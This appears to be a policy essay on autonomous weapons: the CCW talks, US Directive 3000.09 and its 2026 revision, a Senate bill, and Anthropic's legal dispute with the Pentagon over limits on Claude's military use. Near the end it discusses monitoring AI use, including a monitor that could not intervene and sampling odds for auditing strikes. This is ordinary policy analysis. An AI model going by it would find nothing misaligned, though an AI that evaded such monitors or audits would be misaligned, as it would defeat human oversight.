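The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources".

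The practical difference between elaborating an instrument and negotiating one may be small. Diplomats will argue about the same paragraphs either way, and two years is enough time to draft a protocol if everyone wants one. Losing the words "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because a government can now say that it agreed to write something but not to forbid anything. The consensus rule also gives opponents two chances to block a treaty, first over the draft and then over its legal status.

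Løvold concludes that governments serious about limiting these weapons will have to negotiate outside the CCW. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did so for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Voluntary agreements are also hard to secure. At a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

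A treaty outside the CCW could include the ban on weapons that target people, because no single country could veto it. The countries most likely to build such weapons would probably stay out. The treaty could still be useful, since the mine ban seems to have restrained even the United States, which has not joined it. But governments that already expect to need autonomous weapons against a stronger neighbour may be reluctant to give them up.

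## American policy and the dispute with AI companies

The United States opposed a binding treaty in Geneva, but the Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current text dates from January 2023. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision. By then the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, after it refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was suing the government.

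### How Directive 3000.09 works

The directive's central rule is about design. Engineers must build weapons with autonomous functions so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", but it does list things that designers and testers have to achieve:

- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.
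- It completes its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator.
- Trained operators can understand the controls, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off.
- The relevant staff can audit and explain the technology and its data.

So the directive covers design and explainability, which states largely left out of their September report in Geneva.

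Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and has had a preliminary legal review. In the second, they check the test results, the operators' training and a further legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. If the Pentagon later substantially changes the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, the weapon needs both approvals again.

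Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed drones against objects such as missiles. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might, are also exempt. An autonomous gun that defended a base by shooting at people would need approval even if a human supervised it.

| | How the directive treats it | Senior reviews |
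|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects | None |
| Loitering munition that searches for a model of tank | Autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding |
| Software that recommends targets | Semi-autonomous function, or not a weapon system at all | None |

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but not the central rule about human judgement. The directive does not define "urgent" or specify how long a waiver lasts.

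The directive defines autonomous weapons as weapons that attack without further human intervention and explains how to get one approved, so it neither bans them nor requires a person in the loop. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that according to the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the 2023 text does not state this.

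Just Security knows of no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly ruled out doing so. The Whiplash project, which is developing armed jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

### Judgement or control

American officials have deliberately left "appropriate" open. According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon's surroundings. Officials also chose the word "judgment" over "control", and there is a reasonable case for that choice. An officer who fires a torpedo cannot call it back, but she may have thought hard about whether to fire. The person in the light-bulb room controls whether the weapon fires but exercises no judgement. If the main legal concern is how people decide to use force, "judgment" is the better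 word.

An officer's judgement at launch, however good, can be out of date twenty minutes later, for example if a bus pulls up beside the target tank. Control would let her act on a new judgement. So a policy that requires only judgement leaves out part of what people want from control.

A more serious criticism is that "appropriate" sets no minimum. The directive does not limit how long a weapon may search or over what area, and it does not specify what the commander must know about the place. Three officials could approve a munition that searches a town for six hours and call the human judgement involved appropriate. The approval procedure arguably gives the word some meaning, since the officials come from different offices and lawyers have to review the weapon. But the officials all answer to the same defence secretary, and the directive does not require them to publish their reasons,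 so outsiders cannot tell what "appropriate" has meant in practice.

### The changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive, which it must review every year. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct a system. Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a munition that has no radio link.

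A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object to the deadline. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm.

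Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he also wanted Congress to codify the human role in decisions to use force.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing reviews into law. It would also require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, that the weapons record how they select targets, and that the Pentagon keep a database of failures and near misses. It would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

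If the requirement to allow supervision applied to every autonomous weapon, it would set the minimum that the directive lacks. The loitering munition without a radio link would presumably fail. The bill still would not specify how much an operator has to know, and an operator with an off switch but no information would be in the same position as the person in the light-bulb room. The bill would also have the Pentagon's testing office check these weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. As of June, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

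The Pentagon also reportedly changed its doctrine on choosing targets that month. *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), an article in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, says Bloomberg saw the internal documents. The headline says the Pentagon will trust AI to choose targets, but the summary says only that AI will have a more important role in the process. That role could be anything from improving maps to deciding what to attack, so the report is weak evidence of a change in human control.

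The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest available to the public, though the Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it.

Meanwhile, on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use these weapons and is supposed to start operating by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

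### The Anthropic contract

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These details come from the fullest account of the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

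In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, then exchanged draft contract language for three months. On 9 January 2026, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

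Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the company was drawing on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not second-guessing the military about operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

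When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

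Anthropic refused on 26 February. In his statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do what the Pentagon asked. The next afternoon, Trump accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

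Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes. It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person in the loop, that clause seems to forbid very little. OpenAI also said its models would run on cloud servers, not inside weapons, as a physical safeguard.

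### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had used two laws against it. Both laws let the government exclude a company as a supply chain risk, a label meant for dangers such as spying and sabotage.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
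| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the second law, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that officials had acted "on a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". The government had first argued that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery, but had backed away from this claim by then. Lin also noted that just after blacklisting Anthropic, Pentagon officials had told the company "we are very close here" on a contract. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

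The majority in Washington accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Hegseth posted "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". The California ruling, which Anthropic had won under a different law, remained in effect.

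On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, the computer industry's trade association, called the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, though Morse expected it to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). There was no sign of a settlement, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

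These rulings are about how the government may treat a supplier that sets limits, and they do not settle whether the supplier was right to set them.

### Refusing, limiting or supplying everything

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted it to leave Project Maven and never build weapons technology. Google left Maven and made a pledge on weapons, which it dropped in 2025. But other contractors took over its work on Maven, which later helped choose targets in the war against Iran.

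The employees did not stop Maven, but they avoided helping to build it for several years. Forge, who does not blame people for failing to prevent harm, would say that not helping is the aim that counts. In practical terms, refusal also spares a company from having to find out how the army used its work.

Anthropic took a middle position, supplying the military while excluding two uses. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting "in their personal capacities", filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They were defending a company that worked for the military, whereas the protesters of 2018 had wanted Google to stop such work.

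The Pentagon holds that a supplier should accept any lawful use of its product. This leaves more to the government than it may seem to, because Directive 3000.09 is a policy and not a statute, so a use could break the directive and still be lawful. Pentagon staff would have to follow the directive, but the supplier could not rely on it, and the Pentagon can change it.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

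The strongest argument for the government is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with accountable officials. It adds that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. If a ship's air defences relied on software from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, the captain would have little time to consult their legal departments before responding to an incoming missile.

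This is a very good argument against limits that a company can add or reinterpret during a war. It is weaker against limits that the company states before anyone signs, because the government can read the terms and buy from someone else, as Hegseth said it could. A company that declines to sell something does not take over the government's decision, any more than a citizen does by declining to join the army. But if only one company could supply what the military needed, its terms would come close to a veto. The presidential memorandum's plan to use several suppliers is a sensible way to avoid this.

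One argument for the company's side is that the maker of a product usually knows best how it fails. Amodei's point about reliability was like an aircraft manufacturer's warning that a wing will break above a certain speed, which nobody would call dictating air strategy. The Pentagon could reply that a manufacturer should give its warning and let the customer decide, especially when the customer's own rules require it to test weapons. That would be enough if the customer bore all the risk, but the people most at risk from an unreliable autonomous weapon are civilians who have no say in the contract, so the company has some reason to insist.

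Anthropic also gave a moral reason, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A limit based on reliability should end once tests show that a model is good enough, but one based on values would remain despite better test results, and a future Pentagon would be right to expect the same refusal. The company is entitled to both reasons, but it should say which reason each limit depends on.

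On balance, a supplier seems entitled to set limits in advance, and a government is entitled to reject them and buy elsewhere. Neither has a good claim to more. A company should not try to win an argument by switching off software that troops are relying on, and a government that can buy elsewhere does not need to stop the company's unrelated business with other firms.

### Limits that somebody can check

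Anthropic's middle position makes sense only if autonomy comes in degrees. If any use of AI in targeting counted as autonomous warfare, the company would have had to refuse nearly all targeting work. Its limit would have excluded no existing weapon if a weapon had to reason about its own orders to count as autonomous. NOTUS reports that Claude helped with the first 1,000 strikes on Iran, apparently by analysing data and finding likely targets. Such work can stay within Anthropic's terms if a person decides on each strike.

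The limit on "lethal autonomous warfare" has a weakness: it excludes only the most autonomous attacks and sets no standard for how well people supervise the rest. An attack is still permitted if an operator approves a target every twenty seconds, although she may have less real control than the crew of a ship's gun.

Somebody must also be able to check the limit after delivery, and Anthropic could not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called its restrictions "a purely contractual limit", and the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version included a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. Training the model to refuse would not solve the problem either, because a request to rank twelve vehicles by how closely they resemble a certain tank looks the same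 whether an officer will study the answer or a drone will act on it.

OpenAI's reliance on cloud servers is easier to verify. A munition without a radio link cannot use a model that runs only on a server, but such a model could still choose targets for a drone that stays connected.

The White House memorandum bars any company from having the capability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on. A supplier that can enforce its limits by cutting off access has the power that the government wants to eliminate, but one that gives up this power must rely on a promise that its limits will be respected. Fudan University reports that the Council on Foreign Relations linked this provision to the Anthropic dispute.

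An independent auditor might resolve the dispute, because she could inspect records but not switch anything off. The Senate committee's bill would create some of the records she needs, though her checks would be reliable only if nobody had falsified them. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 5 per cent of them had no human approval. An auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. If only 0.5 per cent lacked approval, her chance would fall to about 27 per cent, and she would have to check about 450 strikes to raise it to 95 per cent.

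She would learn more from a more specific limit. A contract could require that a person see an image less than a day old and spend at least two minutes on each target, and the software could log both. But a supplier that wrote such clauses would be close to writing the military's tactics, which the government's side objects to. Congress could write the same requirements into law without that problem. A company could then agree to any lawful use, and the limits would still apply.
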